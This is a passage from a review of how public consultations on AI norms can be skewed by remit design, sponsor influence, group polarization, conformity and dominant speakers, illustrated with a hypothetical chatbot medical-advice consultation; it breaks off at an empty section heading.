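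In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed two panels where the choice of briefing and speakers seems to have mattered. In 2023 the European Commission asked 150 people what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question did not cover whether virtual worlds should be developed at all. The briefing document listed trying on clothes virtually when shopping online as the first benefit, ahead of uses in medicine and education.

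Commission staff supplied the largest share of the expert input, followed by academics and then by companies and IT consultants. At one session the organisers played a three-minute promotional film about Renault's industrial metaverse without presenting a critical view. The experts did not answer participants' early questions until the end of the first weekend, when an improv comedy troupe answered them too. In the last working session, one participant still had to ask for a definition of the metaverse.

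More than a quarter of the panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

The Belgian government's 2024 panel on AI had a similar starting point. It asked 60 people about the further development of AI in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. It invited complaints and concerns, but not the view that development should stop. Most of the opening speakers presented the benefits of AI (deepfakes were an exception), and the organisers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China.

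Petit and Oleart conclude that the design of both panels steered participants towards existing EU policy. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group. 150 Europeans with a better briefing might also have wanted investment and few penalties. Their observations are stronger evidence that participants had too little information to discuss some topics, such as the energy and raw materials that virtual worlds require.

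### Two remits for one chatbot feature

To ask how a chatbot should do something is to presuppose that it should do it. Suppose a developer is adding a memory that carries information from one conversation to the next, and wants norms for information about health. It could choose either of these remits:

- **Remit A:** How should the assistant use what it remembers about a user's health?
- **Remit B:** What, if anything, should the assistant remember about a user's health, and on what terms?

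| Possible norm | Can remit A produce it? | Can remit B produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a remembered illness only when it is relevant | Yes | Yes |
| Never use a remembered illness to recommend products | Yes | Yes |
| Ask before storing anything about health | Doubtful, since this concerns storage rather than use | Yes |
| Forget health information when the conversation ends | No | Yes |
| Detailed rules for families who share an account | Yes, if time allows | Possibly, but the group has less time for details |

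Remit A can also make opponents of the feature look like supporters. Suppose 140 of the 240 participants would prefer the assistant to remember nothing about health, 60 want it to bring up what it remembers only on request, and 40 want it to do so whenever relevant. The closing questionnaire under remit A offers only the last two options, so the 140 choose "on request" because they object to it less. The developer can then truthfully report that 200 of 240 participants (83%) chose "on request", although most of those 200 didn't want the feature at all.

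Remit B also makes assumptions, such as that the assistant should discuss health at all. Every remit does, and this does little harm if nearly all participants would accept the assumptions anyway. A developer that needs the detail of remit A could keep it and add "it should not remember this" to the questionnaire. That would show how many participants object, though they would still have spent the weekend on a different question.

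### Does it matter who pays?

*Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy*, a 2025 briefing by the UK research centre CAST, identifies three ways sponsors and organisers can influence an assembly: through the question, the format and their response to the recommendations. A company that consults the public about its own chatbot can control all three, and it also profits from the chatbot.

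Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, examined the purpose, remit and outcomes of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and compared them with the broader aspirations of deliberative democracy. Petit and Oleart criticize the EU panels more sharply, calling them "citizenwashing", which means that an institution appears to act for the public while leaving no real possibility that the public's input will change anything. The term also covers private sponsors, and it could apply to a consultation under remit A even if every session was fair.

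*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* adds that companies favour orderly processes aimed at reasoned consensus, and argues that the public also needs room to contest decisions. Individuals whom a company has selected to discuss remit A are badly placed to challenge it, while a patients' organisation or a trade union could do so more easily. In France, a civil society group helped write the question because mass protests had put the government under pressure. Chatbot users seldom have that kind of leverage.

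Defenders of company forums point out that outsiders do much of the work. Two Stanford research groups, rather than Meta, wrote *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). Deliberative Polls also usually have an advisory committee, drawn from different sides of the issue, that checks the briefing for balance. *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (Ovadya, 2023) covers Meta's earlier forum on the metaverse, and an embedded observer at that forum reported no attempt by Meta staff to force a result.

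These measures protect against a company rewriting the findings, slanting the booklet or pressuring participants, but they protect less against the influence of the remit. An observer in the room would see no pressure under remit A, because the developer wouldn't need to apply any. According to Democracy Technologies, when Meta's Nick Clegg announced the forum on generative AI, he wrote that people need to be involved in developing the "guardrails that AI systems operate within". That is a reasonable topic, but it assumes that the systems will operate.

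Outside organisers may also have an interest in pleasing sponsors. Petit and Oleart report that Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped run both technology panels, had lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology. But the same firm worked on the much more open French climate convention, so a commercial organiser does not inevitably produce a closed process, and the client's requirements may matter more.

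The climate assemblies give only limited support to the reasonable argument that a company needs a narrow remit to get recommendations it can use. French politicians disliked many of the more ambitious proposals, and by 2024 France had implemented 20% of the convention's measures in full and 51% in part or in modified form, and had abandoned or not yet implemented 22%. But the UK assembly, which had a more technical question and ready-made options, received no formal response from the government.

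## When does discussion make a group more extreme?

Participants influence one another too, even when the question is fair and the facilitator keeps her opinions to herself. One well-known risk is group polarization, in which, after discussion, a group's average view moves further towards the side it already favoured. For example, a group that leaned slightly towards having a chatbot refuse questions about medicines would end up leaning strongly that way. Polarization here refers to this shift, not to a split into two camps, and members' views usually end up closer together.

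Polarization is most likely when nearly everyone in the group starts on the same side and nobody supplies the opposing arguments. In Deliberative Polls, which mix participants at random and give them balanced materials, groups have moderated slightly more often than they have polarized. Neither these discussions nor those in the facilitator studies were about AI norms.

### From risky choices to political opinions

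The research began with James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Stoner asked male graduate students in management how much risk they would accept in various situations, first alone and then in groups. Twelve of the thirteen groups accepted more risk than their members had alone, according to Sunstein's review of this research, *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000). Members' private opinions also became more daring.

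*Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962) reported the same pattern with twelve everyday dilemmas, each with one option that was much riskier but more rewarding if it worked. Participants' private choices shifted toward risk as much as the groups' decisions did, and the shift was still there two to six weeks later, so participants had not just gone along with the group.

Psychologists' name for this, the "risky shift", was misleading because groups became more cautious on some questions, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Groups were moving further in the direction they already leaned. There was a sign of this in Stoner's own data, where groups shifted furthest when members had started out willing to take large risks and hardly at all when they had started near the middle.

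In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that political attitudes could shift in the same way. After discussion, French students became more favourable towards President de Gaulle and more critical of Americans, in line with the views they already held. According to a reference article from EBSCO, the psychologists concluded that polarization is likely whenever a subject involves the participants personally. If so, the carer's group is more likely to polarize when it discusses medicines than when it discusses how long a chatbot's answers should be.

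Sunstein, a legal scholar, brought the finding into debates about democracy and called it "the law of group polarization" in the title of a 1999 paper. His own review shows that "law" is too strong. Groups can move the other way if the people defending the majority view are unpersuasive or the dissenters are unusually convincing. People who have already thought hard about an issue barely move.

Sunstein also distinguishes between a group's joint decision becoming more extreme and its members' private opinions becoming more extreme, which researchers often treat as the same outcome. The two usually happen together, but a unanimity rule may shift the joint decision further than the private opinions if the members with the most extreme views are also the most stubborn. This possibility matters more for a citizens' assembly, which makes joint recommendations, than for a Deliberative Poll, which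 surveys participants individually.

### Why groups shift

One explanation is that members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose four participants lean towards having the chatbot refuse questions about medicines. Each arrives with two reasons for refusing and one for answering. The reason for answering is the same for all four (some people can't get a doctor's appointment), but their reasons for refusing are all different. Once everyone has spoken, each participant knows eight reasons for refusing and only one for answering, so each has grounds to favour refusal more strongly.

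The example works only because the four people brought different reasons. If they had all brought the same two, nobody would have learned anything. This is probably why groups shift little when they discuss familiar issues, since most people have already heard the arguments.

Sunstein points out that it is rational for each person to respond to the arguments they hear. But the arguments raised in a discussion are a biased sample of those that exist. A participant who doesn't allow for this may feel better informed, and has learned new arguments, but can end up further from her considered view.

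The other main explanation is social comparison, which can make a group more extreme even if nobody hears an argument. People want to be seen, and to see themselves, as holding the kind of position their group values. Suppose everyone in a group wants to be slightly more careful about health than the average member. On a scale from 0 (always answer) to 10 (always refuse), each person guesses that the others are at 5 and therefore chooses 6. They learn in the discussion that the average is 6, so anyone who still wants to be more careful than average has to move to 7.

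In an experiment by Teger and Pruitt that Sunstein cites, people who learned one another's positions without discussing them shifted about half as far as people who held a discussion. Social comparison predicts such a shift, but other people's positions are also evidence about the right answer, and someone might move for that reason alone.

In most groups the two explanations predict the same shift. Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, tested them against each other with 455 students in groups split evenly between two sides. The sides should move apart if people mainly compare themselves with others on their own side, but closer together if arguments matter more, because each side hears reasons it lacked. The sides moved much closer together, and the average of the whole group became only slightly more extreme. The result favours the explanation based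 on arguments, though people who compare themselves with the whole group would also move towards the middle.

Psychologists disputed whether arguments alone could make a group more extreme. Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that social comparison motivates the shifts and arguments mainly facilitate them, while *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defended the view that arguments alone can explain them. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of experiments from the previous decade or so found support for both mechanisms. They tended to work together, and arguments tended to have the larger effect.

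That ranking may not hold for every kind of question. Sunstein cites an experiment by Cason and Mui in which groups decided how much money to sacrifice for fairness. It found support for social influence and none for persuasive arguments. People already know the arguments for sharing money, but they are less likely to know the arguments about how a chatbot should handle prescription doses, so a lopsided set of arguments could matter more on that question.

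Other processes seem to contribute. In *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, Sunstein adds that people grow more confident when they find that others agree with them, and that confident people take more extreme positions. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found support in two studies for a simpler explanation, that repeatedly stating one's own view makes it more extreme. A facilitator who asks everyone where they stand after each topic could unintentionally encourage this.

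The explanation matters to an organiser because the remedies differ. A balanced briefing supplies missing arguments but doesn't stop people from wanting to look careful. Having people answer a questionnaire privately removes some of that incentive, although it cannot supply an argument that nobody made.

Some positions are also easier to argue for than others, whoever is in the group. For *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 citizens. Juries systematically awarded higher damages than their median member had chosen beforehand. In 27% of cases, according to Sunstein, the award matched or exceeded the highest amount any member had chosen. Schkade and colleagues attribute the shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that it is easier to argue persuasively for higher awards.

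Arguments for caution may have a similar advantage in a consultation on AI, because "somebody could die" is hard to answer with "most people would find it useful". If so, even well-mixed groups would all shift towards refusal. This is a guess based on juries, and arguments against caution could have the advantage on a subject like political censorship.

### The Colorado experiment

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) report the best-known test of polarization on political questions in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*. They recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, predominantly liberal Boulder and predominantly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in ten small groups, each made up of people from the same city. The groups discussed whether the United States should join a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether same-sex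 couples should be able to enter civil unions. Participants gave their opinions anonymously before the discussion, and again after their group had tried to reach a joint decision.

The liberal groups became more liberal on all three issues and the conservative groups became more conservative, so the gap between the cities widened. Differences within the groups shrank. Schkade and colleagues (2010) stress in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even the anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so participants weren't simply saying what the others wanted to hear.

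If one side had simply had the better arguments on global warming, both cities should have moved the same way. Instead, people in the two cities sincerely and privately changed their minds in opposite directions, which suggests that at least one city's groups moved away from their considered views. But people in the two cities have different values, so their considered views could differ too, and discussion might have made each city's values clearer to its own residents.

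The experiment has other limits. It had only ten groups, and opinions within a group are not independent. All the groups were like-minded, so it does not show what mixed groups would have done under the same conditions. The participants also had no balanced briefing or expert panel.

### Three measures of change in a group

*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest contrary evidence. The study measured how opinions changed in small groups in 21 Deliberative Polls. It put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the neutral midpoint, and calculated three measures for each group on each issue. In the formulas, *m* is the group's average opinion and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely opinions are spread around that average. The numbers 1 and 2 mean before and after the discussion.

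- Homogenization is the fall in the spread of opinions: *H* = *s*₁ − *s*₂
- Polarization is movement towards the nearer end of the scale: *P* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × *S*, where *S* is +1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below
- Domination is movement towards the initial view of the socially advantaged members: *D* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × *R*, where *R* is +1 if those members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below

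Negative values mean the opposite: opinions spread out, the group moved away from the nearer end, or it moved away from its advantaged members.

An invented group of six discusses whether the chatbot should answer questions about medicines, on a scale from 0 (always answer) to 1 (always refuse).

| Member | In the better-educated half? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | No | 0.2 | 0.4 |
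| Shop assistant | No | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bus driver | No | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Teacher | Yes | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Accountant | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Retired surgeon | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | | **0.6** | **0.7** |
| **Standard deviation** | | **0.258** | **0.191** |

Homogenization is 0.258 − 0.191 = 0.067. The group started above 0.5, so *S* is +1 and polarization is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The better-educated members started at an average of 0.8, which is above the group's 0.6, so *R* is +1 and domination by education is also 0.1.

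Polarization and domination always have the same size in a given group because both measure the same change in the average, but their signs can differ. If the members who started at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 had been the three better-educated ones, the same change would have given a domination score of −0.1.

None of the measures identifies a cause. The carer may have changed her view because she deferred to the surgeon or because the bus driver told her about a relative's overdose. The polarization score also doesn't measure how extreme a group ends up. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.1 gets a score of −0.5, which counts as moderation, even though it finishes much closer to an end of the scale.

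### What 21 Deliberative Polls found

The polls took place between 1994 and 2009, eleven in the United States, five in Britain and the rest elsewhere. Sixteen were held face to face and five online. The 5,736 participants discussed subjects including crime, health care and foreign policy in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, so Luskin and colleagues had 2,601 group-issue pairs.

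| Measure | Average | Share of cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

These averages are very small. In a group of twenty, five people would produce a polarization score of −0.025 if each moved a tenth of the scale away from the nearer end and nobody else moved. Homogenization happened more often than not, but only two of twenty people, one at each end of the range, would have to move a tenth of the scale towards the middle to produce a score of 0.015.

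The evidence that groups moderate on average is also weaker than the evidence that they don't strongly polarize. The average polarization score has a standard error of 0.010, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to just below zero. The interval for the share of cases that polarized runs from about 40% to 51%, which includes an even split.

The average participant's answer moved by 0.203, about a fifth of the scale, so Luskin and colleagues reject the explanation that groups showed no consistent pattern because people clung to their opinions. They reason that social pressure should make groups converge, polarize and follow their advantaged members, whereas weighing arguments has no built-in direction. These three tendencies averaged close to zero, which suggests to them that participants were mostly weighing arguments.

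### How much an average can hide

The near-zero average in Luskin and colleagues' study seems to conceal large movements in individual groups. The average opinion in a group moved by 0.092 on a typical issue, ignoring direction. For movements of that size to produce an average polarization score of −0.022, the 45% of cases that polarized must have done so by roughly 0.08 on average, while the others moved the opposite way by roughly 0.10. These shifts are equivalent to almost a full point on a ten-point scale. Much of this movement should cancel out across 24 groups, as facilitators' differing leanings should, but it would not in a single focus group.

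Much of this movement may have been healthy. If people start out at 0.6 only because they have never thought about an issue, good arguments could rightly take them to 0.8, and the measure would record polarization. Luskin and colleagues expect honest weighing of arguments to produce roughly equal amounts of polarization and moderation, because they see no reason to think that people's initial views are generally too extreme or too mild. But social pressure that polarized groups on some issues, combined with learning that moderated them on others, would also give an average near zero. The data rule out a general tendency toward strong polarization, but not social pressure in particular groups.

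There is also a smaller statistical problem, because people don't answer a questionnaire in exactly the same way twice. Suppose a group's settled average is 0.50 but it happens to score 0.52 on the first day. If it later returns to 0.50, the measure records moderation, as it does when a group that happened to score 0.48 returns to 0.50. Random variation therefore pushes the polarization score slightly below zero. The effect should be small, because it arises only for groups that start near the midpoint, but the average score it would have to explain is small too.

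It is unclear how far the result applies beyond Deliberative Polls. Luskin and colleagues name three features that probably limit polarization. Organisers don't ask participants for a joint decision, they discourage shows of hands and statements like "I prefer policy X" during discussion, and they recruit a random sample and assign people to groups at random. The briefings and experts probably help too, because they give participants arguments that their own group might not raise. Since all 21 polls had roughly the same design, comparing them cannot show which feature matters most, and Luskin and colleagues call for experiments that vary the features.

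James Fishkin, a co-author of the study, created the Deliberative Poll and has an interest in showing that it works. This is only a weak reason for caution, because the data are public, the measures are simple to recalculate, and the study reports the unflattering homogenization result. Sunstein, who has done much to publicise the danger of polarization, had already accepted in 2000 that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the materials they receive.

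### Like-minded groups that moderated

Like-minded groups sometimes become more moderate even without balanced briefings, so mixed groups and balanced briefings cannot fully explain why discussion moderates views. For *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) ran an experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Each of 216 participants, mostly students, received 10 points worth €0.50 each and decided how many to keep and how many to give to a local organisation for refugees.

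Participants first decided alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three, some whose members had made similar first decisions and some whose members had made different ones. The groups discussed the choice in an anonymous chat for up to 15 minutes and voted on it. About half the participants were in groups that had to vote unanimously, while in the other groups the middle vote decided. Finally, everyone decided alone again.

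| Average number of points kept | Alone, before | Group vote | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of selfish members | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Groups of generous members | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Mixed groups | 6.16 | 5.51 | 6.08 |

The selfish groups voted to keep almost 2 points fewer than 9.04, whereas the law of group polarization predicts that they would vote to keep more. On Luskin and colleagues' measure, this is a polarization score of −0.185, about eight times the average moderation in the Deliberative Polls. The generous groups also moved towards the middle, but so slightly that it could have been chance.

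The selfish groups had little room to become more selfish, since nobody can keep more than 10 points. This could explain why they didn't polarize, but not why they moved so far in the other direction. People's tendency to follow an unusually high first answer with a more ordinary one can't fully explain that move either, because the same people went back to 8.58 when they were alone again.

Jachimowicz and Puppe think participants followed a norm of fairness. Fairness was the most common theme in the chats, and some selfish members concealed how much they had kept in the first round. The voting rule made little difference overall, and 29 of the 37 groups that didn't need a unanimous vote reached one anyway.

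This fits the social comparison explanation, which says that people move towards whatever position they think others approve of. In Stoner's groups that was apparently the daring position, and in Karlsruhe it was an even split, which is in the middle of the scale. Social pressure can therefore make a group look more moderate than its members are. A consultation that recorded only the Karlsruhe groups' votes would have reported generosity that largely disappeared once people could decide in private.

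The experiment only loosely resembles a public consultation. The average chat lasted about five minutes, and participants didn't know that the researchers had grouped them by their earlier decisions, so they had no sense of being among like-minded people. The researchers also moved the dividing line between "selfish" and "generous" from 5 points to 6 after seeing the first decisions. They explain why, but the change makes the result somewhat less convincing.

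### Which consultations on AI are at risk?

The studies differ in so many ways that no single condition explains their results.

| | Colorado | Deliberative Polls | Karlsruhe, like-minded groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was in each group? | People from one politically one-sided city | A random mix | People with similar first decisions, unaware of it |
| Where did arguments come from? | Members | Members, briefings and experts | Members |
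| Did the group decide jointly? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What did private answers show? | More extreme views | Slight moderation on average | Almost no lasting change |

Having to make a joint decision isn't enough to make a group more extreme, since the Karlsruhe groups had to make one and didn't polarize. Having similar opinions isn't enough either. Members of the Colorado groups had similar opinions, but they also discussed a subject on which they could teach each other new arguments for their own side, and they were probably somewhat aware of being among fellow liberals or conservatives. Sunstein reports that a sense of shared identity increases polarization, and that friendship within a group makes dissent less common.

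A Deliberative Poll on AI norms largely avoids these conditions if it recruits a random national sample and collects answers privately. Individual surveys avoid them completely. Opinion-voting platforms avoid most of them, but one that shows users how others have voted could still shift opinions somewhat through social comparison, as in Teger and Pruitt's experiment.

The risk is greatest when the volunteers all come from one community, one profession or one company's user base. If most of them already agree, assigning them to groups at random will still produce many one-sided groups. Suppose a developer invites its regular users to discuss when the chatbot should refuse medical questions, and 80% of them lean towards fewer refusals. In randomly assigned groups of ten, about 68% of the groups will have at least eight members on that side. If the population were evenly divided, only 11% of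 groups would be that lopsided, and they would lean in both directions. With 24 groups, the developer would have about 16 lopsided groups, nearly all leaning towards fewer refusals, compared with two or three in the divided population.

Polarization would then add to the bias in recruitment. Before any discussion, the users want fewer refusals than the public does. Afterwards they may want even fewer and agree with one another more, and the developer could easily mistake that agreement for strong evidence. People who dislike the direction of the discussion may stop attending, and Sunstein notes that such departures make a group more extreme. A standing online forum of enthusiasts is especially prone to this because leaving is easy.

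Doctors on a panel know far more about medicines than the public, and discussion may correct their factual mistakes. But they share a professional identity, and most of them have seen patients come to harm, while few have gone without care because they couldn't get an appointment. This shared identity and experience, rather than pharmacology, could lead them to a stricter rule than any of them would have written alone.

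A random sample can also be like-minded on a particular norm. If 80% of the public favours refusal, most groups will too, even if the organisers balance them well by age, sex and education. The briefing and the experts then have to supply the case for answering. Organisers can check for this by looking at the answers to the first questionnaire before the groups meet.

Organisers can still have good reason to bring similar people together. Sunstein argues that members of low-status groups often stay quiet in mixed company and may need to talk among themselves before others will hear their views. People with a chronic illness, for example, might find it easier to work out what they want from a medical chatbot without a surgeon present. Finnish experiments suggest that discussion rules can limit polarization even in like-minded groups. The danger is in treating such a group's conclusions as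 the public's view, or in letting it write a norm for everyone without first hearing from people who disagree.

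## How do conformity and dominant speakers alter what a group reports?

Conformity means changing what one says or believes to match the group. People often go along with a majority they privately disagree with, and sometimes they come to share its view. A group's report can also go wrong because one member steers the conversation, or because the only person who knows a crucial fact never mentions it.

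In the best-known experiments on conformity, students gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else had given it. In discussions, men and better-educated people tend to speak more, but groups don't consistently move towards their views. One small study looked at groups discussing an AI system, and the rest of the evidence comes from other subjects, such as wages, electoral reform and the length of lines.

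### Asch's experiments with lines

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which a male college student sat with six to eight others and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were secretly working with Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer, and the student had to speak after hearing most of them.

People who match such lines without pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of the rounds where the majority was wrong. About a quarter never yielded, while some yielded nearly every time.

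Participants made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but adding more opponents made little difference. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. When one other person gave the right answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. If that ally joined the majority halfway through, errors returned to about their usual level.

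Errors fell to 9% even when the dissenter chose a line further from the correct length than the majority did. This suggests that the carer in the medical-advice consultation could find it easier to contradict the retired surgeon once someone else has, even if that person wants something quite different from what she wants.

### Going along or changing one's mind

When Asch interviewed the participants afterwards, some of those who had yielded said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the majority was right. Some hadn't wanted to spoil the results, and others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. All of them underestimated how often they had yielded, so asking participants whether they felt pressure is a poor way to detect it.

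*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes normative influence, where people conform because others expect them to, from informational influence, where they treat other people's answers as evidence about what is true. In the experiment, students who answered anonymously still conformed, but less than those who answered face to face. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* notes that informational influence normally leads to a real and lasting change of belief.

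The distinction determines what a private questionnaire can recover. Suppose the surgeon says firmly that a chatbot should never discuss doses, and the carer disagrees but keeps quiet to avoid an argument. The questionnaire can still capture her view. But if she concludes that a surgeon must know best, she will report his view as her own, even in private.

She may be right to defer to him on how dangerous an overdose is. She has less reason to defer on how much risk is worth taking to help people who can't reach a pharmacist, because that depends partly on values.

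### Do the findings hold up?

Later experiments mostly confirm Asch's result, though the effect is often smaller. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) analysed 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports an average error rate of 25% in the 44 studies that followed Asch's design most strictly.

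Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 202 students in Switzerland, each of whom sat with five people working for the researchers. The students made errors 33% of the time, or 25% if they received a Swiss franc for every correct answer.

The researchers then asked five political questions. When everyone else said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed, compared with 29% when everyone else said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. The gap compares pressure in opposite directions, so it isn't the percentage of people who conform. If both directions worked equally well, the effect of a unanimous group compared with no group would be about half as large. The experiment didn't compare the students' spoken answers with private ones, so it can't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

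Privacy probably wouldn't eliminate conformity. In an early experiment by Crutchfield that Franzen and Mader review, answers were anonymous, yet 58% of people under social pressure agreed that a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened, compared with 19% of people who answered alone. Only 90 people took part.

Unlike the subjects in these experiments, a participant in a randomly composed group will seldom face five strangers who all disagree with her and give no reasons. Franzen and Mader point out that their students may rarely have thought about the political questions and might have resisted more on subjects tied to their identity. Their result is therefore more relevant to questions about chatbots than to debates on, say, abortion.

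Wanting to get the answer right doesn't always protect people from conforming either. Franzen and Mader cite an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 participants tried to identify people they had seen. A cash prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Caring a lot about the result of an AI consultation may likewise lead participants to look to others for answers to hard questions.

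### When only one member knows the decisive fact

A group can reach the wrong conclusion without anyone conforming. In what psychologists call a "hidden profile", the facts that everyone knows favour a worse option, while facts scattered among individual members favour a better one. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that student groups choosing between candidates often missed the best one in this situation, because they mostly discussed what they all already knew.

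Suppose six people consider this norm: "If someone asks about the dose of a common medicine, the assistant should give the dose printed on the leaflet." They would all weigh the facts the same way.

| Fact | Who knows it? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could use the answer to take an overdose | All six | −2 |
| The assistant could confuse medicines with similar names | All six | −2 |
| The answer would save people time | All six | +1 |
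| People who have lost the leaflet usually guess, and often guess too high | A pharmacy assistant | +5 |

The facts that everyone knows add up to −3, so five of the six participants arrive opposed to the norm. All four facts add up to +2, so the whole group would support the norm if everyone knew what the pharmacy assistant knows.

Now suppose that each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know. If *k* people know a fact, the chance that the group hears it is:

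1 − (1 − 0.3)^*k*

This gives an 88% chance that someone mentions a fact all six know, but only a 30% chance for the pharmacy assistant's fact. So in 70% of such groups, the members reject a norm they would all have supported with full information. The true chance could be higher if she is eager to share her experience, or lower if she assumes that everybody has heard of people guessing. Even if she speaks up, nobody else can confirm what she says, and the group may drop it and go back to talking about overdoses.

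A secret ballot can't correct the mistake, because the five opponents are sincere. The 5–1 vote looks like broad agreement with a single outlier. Having many groups doesn't solve the problem either. If four of the 240 people in the medical-advice consultation know the fact, at least 20 of the 24 groups have no member who knows it and depend on the briefing or the expert panel to supply it.

### Who does most of the talking?

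A fact or opinion is also less likely to come up if the person who holds it rarely speaks. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker studied small discussion groups without a facilitator. They varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Women generally spoke less than men, but the gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously and in groups with many women that decided by majority.

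A likely reason is that the others need a lone woman's consent under unanimity rule but can outvote her under majority rule. But needing her consent also gives them a reason to press her to agree, so unanimity could give her more time to speak while making dissent harder.

Members of a Deliberative Poll don't vote as a group, so the finding may not carry over directly. Organisers should still check the composition of small groups, because random assignment won't balance all of them. If half of all participants are women, about 17% of groups of ten, or about four of the 24 groups, will contain three women or fewer.

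Another study of an online Deliberative Poll, Shaping Our Future, measured who spoke and whether they influenced the result. In May 2021, 664 young Americans, mostly students, discussed electoral reform, climate jobs and economic inequality. They met in 60 small groups on the first day and 56 on the second, and software ran the discussions.

Participants with social advantages spoke more. Men spoke for 34% longer than otherwise similar women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. On those days, White participants spoke for 22% and 27% longer than others, and graduates for 30% and 54% longer than people still studying for a first degree. On the first day, 61 of 589 people said nothing, and those with the least education were the most likely to stay silent.

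The advantaged participants also gave more reasoned arguments, which many scholars treat as a sign of good deliberation. They did so mainly because they spoke for longer, as the number of arguments closely tracked speaking time (correlation about 0.95). Men's language was somewhat more formal. Gender, race and education together explained only 2–3% of the differences in speaking time.

Members who spoke more did not reliably move their group. Groups shifted towards the initial view of their advantaged members in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on the definition of advantage. The figure for men was 55%, compared with 46% in the 21 earlier Deliberative Polls that Luskin and colleagues analysed, where domination averaged close to zero. Participants also did not consistently move towards the most vocal quarter of their group. The gap between their own views and those of the vocal members had a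 clear overall effect on only two of eight proposals, and those two effects were in opposite directions.

These results count against a general tendency for privileged speakers to get their way, but do not rule out that they do so on particular topics. On a regional minimum income and a wealth tax, for example, less-educated participants seemed more inclined than others to defer to the vocal members, though the opposite was true of funding for climate jobs.

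Equal speaking time doesn't guarantee equal influence. Beauvais found in 2021 that the same argument carried less authority when it came from a character who appeared to be a woman.

### Union leaders in Myanmar

One member with a definite position can sway a group without formal authority over it. *Leaders in Social Movements* (Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues, 2025) showed this with garment workers in Myanmar who were discussing the national minimum wage before planned negotiations in 2020. The workers talked for 30 minutes in 202 groups of five or six. The researchers randomly placed a junior union leader in some groups, without announcing who the leaders were or telling them what to do.

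Afterwards, workers whose group had included a leader were closer to the wage that the union's leaders preferred. The average distance was about 930 kyat a day instead of 1,190, a 22% reduction (95% confidence interval about 5% to 39%). The legal minimum at the time was 4,800 kyat. Views within these groups also became more alike but did not clearly move towards the median worker's view, so the leaders were not just helping the groups find their own middle ground.

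The leaders hardly ever mentioned their position in the union. Judging from the transcripts, they made up about a fifth of their groups, but in 39% of cases they were the first to name the wage that the group later wrote down. The effect was similar for leaders from another factory, whom few of the workers had met.

Other workers spoke about a third fewer words when a leader was present, but they reported more engagement and a much stronger sense that the group had reached a consensus. An organiser relying on satisfaction surveys would have concluded that the groups with leaders were better.

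They may have been better in some respects, because the union may have known more about what employers could pay, and a worker who learned this had good reason to reconsider. Workers in factories with a union may also trust its leaders more than members of the public would trust a campaigner or a developer's employee who joined their group. The experiment still shows that a prepared participant can shift a group's views towards an organisation's position while everyone feels they agreed freely.

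### Novices discussing an AI system

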